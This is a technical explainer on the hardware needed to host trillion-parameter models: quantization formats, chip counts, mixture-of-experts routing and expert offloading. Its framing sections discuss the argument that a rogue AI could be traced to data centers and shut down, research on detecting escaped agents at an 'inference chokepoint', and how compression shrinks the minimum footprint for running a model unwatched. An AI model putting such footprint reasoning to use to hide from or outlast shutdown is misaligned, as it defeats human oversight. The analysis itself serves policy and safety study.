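# The hardware needed to host frontier-scale AI models and its concentration in large data centers

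## Basic terms and the question at issue

A large language model is a computer program that produces text and, in current versions, also code and commands to other software. It does this using numbers learned in training, called parameters or weights. The most capable models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, and a computer running such a model needs fast access to all of them. AI companies therefore spread each model over many chips and house the chips in data centers, which supply electricity and cooling on an industrial scale.

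Training sets a model's weights. Hosting, also called inference or serving, uses the trained weights to respond to requests, and continues for as long as anyone uses the model. The hardware needed for hosting largely determines what a model costs to run. It also comes up in debates about AI safety, because some researchers expect that a dangerous AI would be easier to find and switch off if it could run only in large data centers.

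### The machines

Frontier-scale AI models run on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google makes its own accelerators, called TPUs. Most accelerators come packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and can send it several terabytes of data per second. A server is a single computer, often with eight accelerators. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers. In newer designs, the whole rack works almost as one large machine.

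The calculations below most often use Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, the rack is a little over two meters tall, with a cross-section of about half a square meter. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center uses.

### One request, from prompt to answer

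Suppose a user pastes in a long document and asks for a summary. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, the document and the request come to 8,000 tokens, and the summary will be 1,000 tokens long.

The model processes the 8,000 input tokens in parallel, in a stage called prefill. Each weight that the chips fetch from HBM is used for thousands of tokens at once, so the chips do a lot of arithmetic for every byte moved, and the speed of that arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill produces a KV ("key-value") cache, which stores intermediate results so that the chips don't have to reprocess the document for every word of the answer.

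In the next phase, decode, the model produces the summary one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chips must read the weights from HBM again and do a small amount of arithmetic with them. According to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the weights loaded for a single token are used only once before the next step. The arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, so the speed of memory limits the speed of decode.

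Gradient Updates' *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an analysis in a newsletter that Epoch AI publishes, attaches numbers to these steps. Its example is Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI with about 1 trillion weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The HBM in one NVL72 rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation can deliver 576 terabytes per second in total, so one pass over the weights takes

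500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds.

A summary of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 such passes, or about 0.87 seconds of reading weights. Prefill needs the pass only once.

### Why many requests share one set of weights

A rack that did all this for one user would waste most of its capacity, so operators group requests into a batch and process them in the same step. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each decode step the hardware loads the weights once for the whole batch but must read a separate KV cache for each conversation.

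In Gradient Updates' model, moving the data needed to write 1,000 tokens for each of *B* users takes 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. Reading the weights, which all users share, takes 868 milliseconds. Reading each user's private cache, which averages about 265 megabytes for conversations of this length, adds half a millisecond. The rack needs about 0.91 seconds for 87 users and about 1.3 seconds for 870, so producing ten times the output takes less than one and a half times as long.

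Serving many users from one set of weights also saves memory. The caches of 870 users take up roughly 240 gigabytes, in addition to the 500 gigabytes for the weights. Giving each user a separate set of weights would take 435 terabytes.

For requests of this size, larger batches increase throughput only up to about 870 users, when the arithmetic units have no idle time left. This estimate assumes that the units start the next batch's prefill during pauses in decode. Beyond that limit, a bigger batch produces no more tokens per second and makes each user wait longer. Longer documents lower the limit. With 25,000 input tokens instead of 8,000, it falls to about 130 users.

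These are ideal figures. When the analysts fitted their model to 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, they found that Nvidia hardware reached about 65% of its advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of its advertised memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Their corrected estimate for one rack is 400,000 output tokens per second, including the gain from speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. The correction changes the speeds considerably, but the reason for sharing the weights still applies.

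### Stored models and running agents

The word "copy" can refer to either a stored model or an agent. A stored model is one complete set of weights loaded into the memory of a group of chips. An agent is one running thread of the model, with its own task and context. A rack that serves 870 agents at once holds a single stored model. Adding another agent takes hundreds of megabytes of memory if its context is short, whereas adding a second stored model takes another 500 gigabytes and the chips to hold it. A claim that an AI "made a million copies of itself" could therefore mean a million agents or a million stored models, which would require very different amounts of hardware.

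A language model alone is not an agent, as Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. An agent also needs ordinary software that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls on tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model. This software can run on a consumer laptop with an internet connection and send its requests to a company's data center, which hosts the model. An agent that hosts its own weights also needs the more powerful hardware required to run the model.

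So saying where an AI "is" takes some care. Deleting the software on the laptop ends one agent but leaves the stored model running for everyone else. Cutting power to the rack halts every agent that depends on it, though an agent whose notes survive elsewhere could resume if it found another stored model to use.

### The argument from large hardware

According to the safety argument, an AI capable of doing great harm on its own needs a large amount of specialized hardware. This hardware sits in a limited number of data centers, and governments know where these are or could find out. A hostile AI could not hide on most machines, as a computer virus can, so the authorities could trace it to the data centers where it was running and turn it off.

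Epoch AI notes that very large data centers have to keep their cooling equipment outdoors, where satellite images show it. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), roughly estimates how large a data center must be for states to find it. It measures size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator that predates the GB200. According to the draft, sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably locate sites down to around 10,000.

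Bollinger and colleagues focus more on network traffic than on buildings. They argue that every reasoning step of a frontier agent has to pass through a small number of cloud providers, and they call this the "inference chokepoint". They consider it the most reliable structural place to look for a rogue agent at present. Their argument applies most directly to an agent that uses a model stored in someone else's data center, and less to one that has obtained the weights and runs them on its own hardware.

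*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) discusses the last step, switching the system off. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. They write that shutting AI systems down is "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are contained to data centers. They treat an AI that has spread across personal computers as a separate and much harder case.

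### Three ways to measure the hardware

"A large amount of hardware" is too vague to test, because the answer depends on what the hardware is supposed to achieve.

A model's minimum footprint is the least hardware that can run it, regardless of speed or cost. A machine that takes a minute to produce each word still qualifies, provided that the output is the model's own. The minimum footprint affects whether a single stored model could run somewhere that nobody is watching.

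The economical footprint is the hardware on which the model runs at a competitive cost per token. It is usually much larger than the minimum needed to run the model, since big batches on closely linked chips lower the cost per token. Moonshot's launch announcement for Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to its K2 models, recommends installations of 64 or more accelerators for efficiency (Kimi, 2026). The economical footprint would matter to an AI that had to cover its costs by selling work, as it does to human operators now.

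The fleet footprint is the hardware needed to run a stated number of agents at a stated speed. For example, 100,000 agents that each produce 35 tokens per second, the slowest pace that Gradient Updates assumes users will accept, produce 3.5 million tokens per second in total. At 400,000 tokens per second per rack, a model like Kimi K2.6 would need about nine racks, provided each agent's context is as short as in the summary example. Agents on long tasks carry much more context, so they need more racks.

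Newspaper printing offers a rough parallel. "What it takes to print a newspaper" could mean the smallest press that can print a page, the press that prints copies at the going price, or the hall of presses that prints a city's morning edition. Nobody would use one as an estimate of another, but in arguments about AI this kind of substitution is easy to miss. Running a trillion-parameter model on a few machines in an office gives some evidence about the minimum footprint, but very little about whether a hundred thousand agents could work from that office. Likewise, the size of a commercial data center does not prove that the model inside could not run in a smaller facility.

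### Which models the figures describe

The developers of the leading closed models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do not publish their models' parameter counts, and outsiders know little about the rest of the design. Worked figures therefore have to come from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect.

Kimi K2.6 is the main example. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) introduced its model family with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Kimi K3 is the larger case. Moonshot put its full weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on July 27, 2026, under a license that allows people to modify the model and run it on their own machines (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). According to Kimi, K3 still trailed the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall when it came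 out.

Using K2.6 to stand in for a leading closed model involves some guesswork. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, it scores close to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and eight points below GPT-5.5 of April 2026. Gradient Updates tries to infer relative size from prices. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. If OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin and Moonshot sells near cost, GPT-5.5 is still almost four times as expensive to serve, so the analysts guess that it is significantly larger. Both margins are also guesses. Cost per token depends heavily on how many weights are active at each step, so price is a weaker guide to the total number of weights that must be held in memory. If GPT-5.5 is in fact larger, figures for K2.6 will understate the hardware behind a model like it.

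## Memory needed to hold the weights

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. Developers have some freedom to choose the number of bits, so two models with the same number of parameters can need quite different amounts of hardware.

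### Number formats

For years, most developers stored each weight in 16 bits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight bits give the rough size as a power of two, and seven bits make the value more precise. The 8-bit formats known as FP8 work the same way but use fewer bits for size and precision.

Four bits allow only 16 codes, too few to cover the range of values in a large model. Four-bit formats therefore divide the weights into small groups and give each group a shared scale factor. The chip recovers each weight by multiplying its code by the group's scale factor.

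Kimi K3 uses a format called MXFP4, in which every 32 weights share one 8-bit scale. The 4-bit codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign, and the scale is always a power of two. If the largest weight in a group is 0.047, dividing it by a scale of 1/128 gives almost exactly 6. Another weight in the group, 0.020, becomes 2.56. The nearest code is 3, so the chip treats that weight as 3/128, or about 0.023.

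Storing weights at lower precision usually has little effect on a model's answers, even though it introduces some error into nearly every weight and a single weight can be off by 17%. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large Korean model, compares the model's scores on eleven benchmarks at 8 bits and at 4. The average fell from 78.95 to 78.19, so the 4-bit version kept 99% of the score. Scores on two mathematics tests dropped by about 2.5 points each, while the score on one coding test rose by 1.2. The memory needed fell from 646 GB to 370 GB. It did not fall by half because the developers converted only the experts, the parallel sub-networks that hold most of the weights in models of this type.

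Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 by simulating the 4-bit format in training, from supervised fine-tuning onward, so the model learned weights that still work after rounding. The 4-bit version is therefore the original model, and users aren't missing out on a more precise one.

### Why Kimi K3 takes up more than 1.4 terabytes

By the formula, 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 1.4 TB, but the published files total about 1.56 TB. The difference of 160 GB would fill two H100s, and it has two causes that contribute about equally.

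Kimi K3's weights take up more than 4 bits each on average, for two reasons. First, every 32 weights in 4-bit form share an 8-bit scale factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25 bits. Second, Moonshot kept some of the model at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists the parts that the model's settings file leaves out of the 4-bit conversion, including attention, the output layer and the image-processing components. A count in *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, VESSL AI's modified version of the model, is consistent with this. Of K3's 249,694 blocks of weights, 247,296 are in 4-bit form, and all of those belong to the "routed" experts, which the model chooses among for each token.

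The published dimensions show how much each part weighs. K3 has 92 layers with experts, 896 routed experts in each layer, and three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers in each expert:

92 × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 2.72 trillion weights.

The technical report for Kimi K3 gives a more exact total of 2.78 trillion parameters, which leaves about 57 billion for everything else. Most of those are in the attention layers.

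| Part of Kimi K3 | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2.72 trillion | 4 | 1,361 GB |
| Scales for the routed experts | n/a | 0.25 | 85 GB |
| Everything else | 57 billion | 16 | 115 GB |
| Total | 2.78 trillion | | 1,561 GB |

The sum matches the size of the files. If Moonshot had stored all 2.78 trillion parameters at exactly 4 bits each, they would take up 1,390 GB. The scales add 85 GB, and storing 57 billion of the parameters (2%) at 16 bits instead adds another 86 GB.

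A model's file can grow even when part of the model is stored in fewer bits. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026) stores K3's attention weights in 8 bits instead of 16, yet the download is about 1.6 TB, slightly more than the original. Its experts use Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, which has a scale for every 16 weights instead of every 32 as in MXFP4. This doubles the space the experts' scales take up, adding 85 GB, which is more than the smaller attention weights save.

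### Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

Gradient Updates assumed that Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB, but its files come to about 595 GB, according to Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs. Moonshot stores the model's experts as 4-bit integers. If each group of 32 weights shares a 16-bit scale, each weight takes up 4.5 bits, which would explain about 63 GB of the difference. The rest comes from parts stored at higher precision and a total slightly above 1 trillion parameters. At 595 GB, reading all the weights once on a GB200 rack takes about 1.03 milliseconds at the advertised memory speed, up from 0.87 in the earlier example.

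The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on April 24, 2026. At 4 bits each, the parameters would fill 800 GB, and the published files total about 865 GB. The model has 61 layers with 384 routed experts each, according to the reference page *DeepSeek V4* (2026), and its dimensions imply about 1.55 trillion expert weights. These take up 822 GB at 4.25 bits each. The remaining 43 GB holds the other parts, which DeepSeek stores mostly in 8 bits. Using 8 bits for these parts keeps V4-Pro's files within about 8% of the 4-bit estimate, whereas K3's files exceed its own 4-bit estimate by 12%.

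### From gigabytes to chips

A chip cannot devote all of its HBM to weights, because it also needs working memory for the results it passes from one layer to the next and room for the KV cache of every conversation in progress. Operators limit how much of each chip's memory the serving software can use. The limit is 90% in NVIDIA's instructions for its version of Kimi K3, and 95% in the instructions for running Kimi K3 in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The software loads the weights first, and the caches and working memory share what is left under the limit.

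Using the more cautious figure, the smallest number of chips that can hold a model is

chips = weights ÷ (0.9 × HBM per chip), rounded up.

The table applies this to Nvidia's eight-chip servers and one of its 72-chip racks. "Yes" means the weights fit in the server or rack, and the number is the fewest chips of that type that could hold them.

| Hardware | HBM per chip | Usable HBM in total | Kimi K2.6 (595 GB) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (865 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) |
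|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H100 | 80 GB | 576 GB | No, 9 chips | No, 13 chips | No, 22 chips |
| 8 × H200 | 141 GB | 1,015 GB | Yes, 5 chips | Yes, 7 chips | No, 13 chips |
| 8 × B200 | 180 GB | 1,296 GB | Yes, 4 chips | Yes, 6 chips | No, 10 chips |
| 8 × B300 | 288 GB | 2,074 GB | Yes, 3 chips | Yes, 4 chips | Yes, 7 chips |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 186 GB | 12,053 GB | Yes, 4 chips | Yes, 6 chips | Yes, 10 chips |

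Real installations usually use more chips than these numbers, because serving software tends to split a model evenly across 4, 8 or 16 chips, so a model that needs 13 chips runs on 16.

K3 is far too big for a server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB of HBM before setting any aside for working memory. VESSL AI tried a slightly more compact 4-bit format, with one scale for every 128 weights, but this version did not fit either. It runs on 16 H200s in two servers. Eight B200s come closer but are still not enough. Nvidia quotes 180 GB per chip in its eight-chip servers and 192 GB elsewhere, but even at 192 GB per chip, the total is 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little for the weights alone.

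Eight B300s can hold the model, with 513 GB to spare under the 90% limit. Dell lists only one of its servers as compatible with Kimi K3, and that server contains B300s. The spare memory limits how much the server can process at once. NVIDIA validated its version on eight B300s with contexts of up to 196,608 tokens and at most 32 requests at a time, although the model can handle contexts of about a million tokens. One B300 server is enough to run K3, but the vLLM instructions recommend several servers for heavy traffic.

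The tightest fit in the table is K2.6 on eight H100s, which together have 640 GB of memory, 45 GB more than the weights. Hyperstack describes this as the smallest practical setup for a brief trial and gives eight H200s as the reference configuration. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* page also lists a requirement of about 640 GB in total. The *Kimi K2.6* page for SGLang, another serving program, specifies chips with at least 140 GB each, which rules out the H100.

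Units matter in a case this close, because some sources count in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal ones. This is why *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a reduced version of the model, lists the original at 555 GB. The developer made the reduced version because the original leaves no usable room for a KV cache on four H200s. Merging some of the experts cut the size to 422 GB but lowered quality somewhat. The advertised capacities of the H100 and H200 are also in binary units, so those chips hold a little more than the table suggests. Among the yes-or-no entries, only K2.6 on H100s is close enough for this to matter.

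The entries also assume that nobody compresses the models further. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* stores K3's experts in a mixture of 2-, 3- and 4-bit codes that averages 2.5 bits per weight. If the other parts stay at 16 bits, the whole model takes up about 0.96 TB and fits on eight H200s. Compression changes the weights Moonshot trained, and whether the result still counts as K3 depends on how much ability it has lost. For the safety argument, a slightly weaker K3 on an older server could be nearly as worrying as the original. The chip counts in the table are therefore minimums for the models as published, and a determined user could run a compressed version on fewer chips.

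### The growth of the largest open models

An updated version of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters and that its successor, DeepSeek-V3, had 671 billion that December. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, came out between the two. Kimi K2 reached 1 trillion in July 2025. No leading open model passed it until DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 surpassed V4-Pro three months later. Moonshot noted at K3's launch that Kimi models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. No larger open-weight model appears to have come out by early December 2026.

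From DeepSeek-V3 to K3, the number of parameters grew about fourfold in 19 months, but the memory needed to hold them grew much less. DeepSeek published V3 in 8-bit form, at roughly 670 GB, and K3's files are only about 2.3 times as large. Over the same period, the HBM in Nvidia's eight-chip servers grew from 1,128 GB with H200s to 2,304 GB with B300s. In both cases, one server of the latest type could hold the largest open model.

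That balance between models and servers may not last. The switch from 8-bit to 4-bit weights halved the memory per parameter, and developers cannot repeat that step many times. Unless they learn to train good models at 2 bits or fewer, the memory needed will grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters. More HBM per chip could offset that growth.

### Estimates for closed models

Outsiders can estimate the size of a closed model from its price, its speed and the hardware it runs on.

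K3's size is public, so it can be used to check Gradient Updates' price comparison between GPT-5.5 and K2.6. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3 and $4 for K2.6, a ratio of 3.75. If size were proportional to price, K3 would have about 3.9 trillion parameters. It has 2.78 trillion, so the method overestimates its size by 40%, even though the same company set both prices. K3 has 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2.6, which is closer to the price ratio.

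These figures allow a rough estimate of GPT-5.5's size. Gradient Updates estimated that GPT-5.5 costs almost four times as much to serve as K2.6. If cost is proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have about 120 billion of them. The DeepSeek and Kimi models above have between 11 and 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, which would put GPT-5.5's total between 1.4 and 4 trillion. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the low end would fit on one server of H200s and the high end would just exceed one server of B300s. The estimate depends on a guess about OpenAI's profit margin and on the assumption that GPT-5.5's design resembles those of the Chinese models, so the true figure could easily lie outside this range.

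Memory speed limits how large a model can be at a given output speed, because with a large batch the model reads nearly all of its weights at each step. If each user receives 50 tokens per second and each step produces one token per user, a step lasts 20 milliseconds. In that time, a GB200 rack running at 30% of its advertised 576 TB per second, the share that Gradient Updates found in practice, can read about 3.5 TB. This has to cover the users' caches as well as the weights, so the model can have at most about 6.5 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each.

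Outsiders rarely know any of these inputs except the speed. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per step, the limit triples. If the company runs the model on two racks, it doubles again. With a small batch, the chips read only some of the experts, so the calculation is little help in estimating the total. A service may also be slow just because its operator prefers large, cheap batches.

The hardware a company uses to serve a model also limits the model's size, because the weights have to fit in memory. A model that runs on a single server with eight H200s can have at most 1.9 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits per parameter, or about 1 trillion at 8 bits. This limit was useful for estimating model sizes when eight-chip servers were the norm. A GB200 rack can hold more than 22 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits, several times the size of any model discussed here, so knowing that a company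 uses these racks hardly narrows the range of possible sizes.

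## Why mixture-of-experts models save computation but not memory

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, but the model uses less than 4% of its parameters to compute each token. K3, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which send each token through only a few of their experts. The amount of arithmetic depends on the experts a token passes through, but memory has to hold every expert a token might need.

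### How a token reaches its experts

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. In a typical layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. A dense model has one large feed-forward network per layer, and every token uses all of it. An MoE model has a pool of smaller networks instead, plus a router that chooses among them. Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues (2026), in *XShare*, describe the usual procedure:

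1. The router multiplies the token's current representation, a long list of numbers, by a small matrix of learned weights. This gives every expert a score.
2. The software selects the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
3. Each selected expert processes the token.
4. The layer adds the experts' outputs together, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and *k* is 2. The token goes to the two experts that scored 0.6 and 0.3. The layer rescales those two scores to sum to 1, which gives weights of two-thirds and one-third, and combines the experts' outputs in that proportion.

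K3 does this on a much larger scale. Each of its 92 MoE layers has 896 routed experts and selects 16 of them for each token, so one token involves 1,472 selections. Two "shared" experts in each layer also process every token. K3 compresses the token's representation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the routed experts, which halves the size of each routed expert. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *LatentMoE* to get more accuracy per arithmetic operation and per parameter.

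### Total and active parameters

A model's active parameters are those it uses to compute one token. Each takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the number of arithmetic operations per token is about twice the number of active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts used per layer | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
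| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 8 of 384 | 64 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | 98 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 208 billion |

The expert counts for K2.6 are those of the original Kimi K2. Raschka (2026) notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that K2.5, the version between them, has a similar design to K2.

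Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article published before Moonshot released that figure, estimated 50 billion, which is the total multiplied by the share of experts selected (16 of 896, or 1.8%). The 16 selected experts in each layer do account for about 49 billion active parameters, but another 55 billion are in the attention layers, the shared experts and other parts that every token uses.

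Adding experts makes a model larger without adding arithmetic, as long as each token still uses the same number of them. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes a model with 256 routed experts per layer, up from 192 in the previous version, while the active parameters stayed at 33 billion. The model's dimensions imply that the extra experts hold about 170 billion weights, a quarter of the total. These weights stay in memory even when a token uses none of them.

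### Why the unused experts stay in memory

The router in a model's fiftieth layer can't choose experts until the forty-ninth layer has finished. The software therefore can't identify those experts until just before it uses them, and the next token will probably require a different set. *DeepSeek V4* describes a partial exception. V4-Pro uses a router in 58 of its layers, but in the first three a fixed rule assigns experts according to the token's identity, so the software could look them up in advance.

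Fetching experts from outside the GPU as each token needs them is slow. The routed experts that K3 uses for one token take up about 26 GB. PCIe 5.0, a standard connection between a GPU and the rest of a computer, moves at most about 64 GB per second, so copying those experts would take about 0.4 seconds per token. The HBM in a single B300 can deliver the same amount in about 3 milliseconds.

Serving many users at once brings most of the experts into use at every step. If a layer has *E* experts and each token uses *k* of them, the chance that a token skips a given expert is 1 − *k*/*E*. If the router favors no expert and the tokens choose independently, the chance that all *B* tokens in a batch skip it is (1 − *k*/*E*)^*B*. The expected share of experts that the batch uses is therefore

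1 − (1 − *k*/*E*)^*B*.

| Tokens in the batch | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 28.6% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| 64 | 74.0% | 63.5% | 68.4% |
| 256 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 99.0% |

With 256 users, K3 reads almost all of its weights at every step, though each token still uses only 16 experts per layer. Speculative decoding has the same effect with fewer users, because every drafted token adds to the batch. With three drafted tokens each, 64 users produce a batch of 256 tokens. Vankov and colleagues found that consecutive drafted tokens share two to three times as many experts as unrelated tokens do, so the share read in this case would be somewhat below 99%.

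The earlier estimate of 0.87 milliseconds for a rack to read all of K2.6's weights therefore applies to a batch of several hundred users. A step for a single user would take less time.

MoE models also need larger batches to keep the chips busy. At a batch size of 256, each of K3's experts processes fewer than five tokens on average, which is very little work for the time spent loading its weights. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, estimate that a dense layer needs a batch of 100 to 200 tokens before arithmetic, and not memory speed, limits decode. For Qwen3, an Alibaba model that uses one in 16 of its experts per token, they put the figure at about 1,600. K3 uses one in 56, so it would need several thousand. (The limit of 870 users given earlier for K2.6 is lower because it counts the arithmetic for prefill as well.)

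### How real routing differs from the formula

Real routers favor some experts over others. In *ISER-MoE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts V4-Pro used while processing 18.2 million prompt tokens, mostly from coding agents. In an average layer, the four busiest of the 384 experts received 13% of the assignments, compared with 1% under uniform routing.

This skew reduces the share of experts in use only slightly if the other 380 experts evenly split the 87% of assignments they received. A batch of 64 tokens would then use about 59% of all experts, compared with the formula's 63.5%. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 380 receive more assignments than others.

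Three research groups have compared the formula with measurements:

- Vankov and colleagues report a close match for DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of 256 experts. The formula gives 57 experts for a batch of 8 and 163 for a batch of 32.
- Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, tested Qwen3.6-35B, which also uses 8 of 256. A batch of 64 read about 75% of the expert weights, while the formula gives 87%. Their largest batch read nearly all of them.
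- Oncescu and colleagues found the biggest gap. For a version of Qwen3 that uses 8 of 128 experts, the formula gives 82 experts for a batch of 16, but they measured an average of 49.

The last result exaggerates the error, because 16 was the maximum batch size and some batches were smaller. Each batch also came from a single benchmark, and tokens from similar tasks tend to use the same experts. Expert use in a public service with a wide mix of requests should be closer to what the formula predicts. If K3's routing is about as uneven as that of Qwen3.6-35B, 64 users would need 55% to 60% of its experts at each step instead of 68%.

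Developers try to keep routing even because an expert that receives few tokens learns little, and an overloaded one delays the rest of the layer. Usually, training software adds a correction to each expert's score, repeatedly raising it for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones. K3's method, Quantile Balancing, directly calculates the correction that would give each expert its target share, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Routing that is balanced in training can still be uneven in use. *MoEntwine* (2025) reports that when eight devices shared a model's experts, the busiest handled up to 2.9 times the average load. The most heavily used experts stayed fairly constant while the model worked on one kind of task, such as mathematics.

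An operator with a narrow workload can delete the experts it seldom uses, but this may not save computation or memory overall. Park and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B for decode but kept the full model for prefill. After a little retraining, decode ran up to 1.81 times as fast with little loss of accuracy. Without retraining, the reduced model often had similar test scores but behaved differently. On one set of mathematics problems, its median answer grew from 2,400 tokens to about 5,800, so it needed far more computation for the same work. The full set of experts also had to remain in memory somewhere for prefill.

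### Keeping idle experts in cheaper memory

Slower memory is more practical for a single user because each token uses only a small share of the model. When K3 produces one token at a time, it reads about 138 GB per token, or 9% of its files. The 16 selected experts in each layer make up 26 GB of this, and the 16-bit parts that every token uses make up the other 112 GB. The 16-bit parts fit in one B200's HBM, and the 1.45 TB of routed experts could sit in the computer's ordinary memory, which costs less per gigabyte.

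This arrangement is called expert offloading. The GPU usually also caches experts that it has used recently or is likely to need soon. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes two ways to handle a selected expert that is missing from the cache. The software can copy the expert's weights to the GPU, or the computer's main processor (CPU) can do the arithmetic where the weights already are and send back the result. Sending the result transfers far less data than copying the weights, but a CPU does arithmetic much more slowly than a GPU.

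Prefetching reduces the time spent waiting for experts to be copied. While the GPU works on one layer, the software predicts which experts later layers will need and starts moving them, but many of these transfers turn out to be useless. *Accelerating Offloading-Based MoE Inference by Interleaving Concurrent Requests* (2026) found that a cache with 30% of a model's experts already held 54% of those needed next, so the prefetcher had to find the rest among many experts that were mostly not needed. *SpecPrefetch* (2026) found that too much prefetching reduced the benefit because the extra transfers competed for the same connection.

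*SeqMoE* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that better predicts which experts a model will need. A small neural network uses the history of expert use across all the model's layers to forecast several tokens ahead. A scheduler then decides which experts to copy first, based on how likely each one is to be needed and how soon. When the cache is full, the system removes the experts least likely to be used soon.

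The researchers tested this on four models with between 31 and 284 billion parameters. With 45% of the experts in GPU memory, the needed expert was already there 97% of the time, and the models ran at 80% of the speed they reached with all their weights on the GPU. The best competing system reached 51.5% of that full-GPU speed, and the others at most 28%. Copying experts to the GPU only on demand gave about 2%.

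Small improvements in prediction matter because each token needs so many experts. DeepSeek V4-Flash, the largest model in the test, uses 6 experts in each of 43 layers, or 258 per token. Even if 97% are already loaded, about eight are missing, and each one can delay the calculation.

If the method worked equally well for K3, keeping 45% of the experts on GPUs, along with the parts that every token uses, would take about 766 GB. Five B200s could hold that, half as many as the full model needs, and K3 would run at four-fifths of its normal speed. But this is a large extrapolation, because K3 is ten times the size of V4-Flash.

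Offloading works less well for prefill, even with one user. When an agent runs a command that returns 300 tokens of output, the model processes them all together, and by the formula they would use nearly every expert in V4-Flash. *Ostinato* (2026) measured this on a workstation whose four GPUs had room for 75 GB of V4-Flash's experts. When an agent read 128 to 511 new tokens, a system that did all the work on the GPUs had to copy at least 17.7 GB of weights on average. With one GPU, the minimum rose to 81 GB. *Ostinato* instead has the GPUs compute the experts they hold while the CPU computes the rest. With this method, coding agents waited 0.82 seconds, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 seconds for programs that ran all the experts on the CPU.

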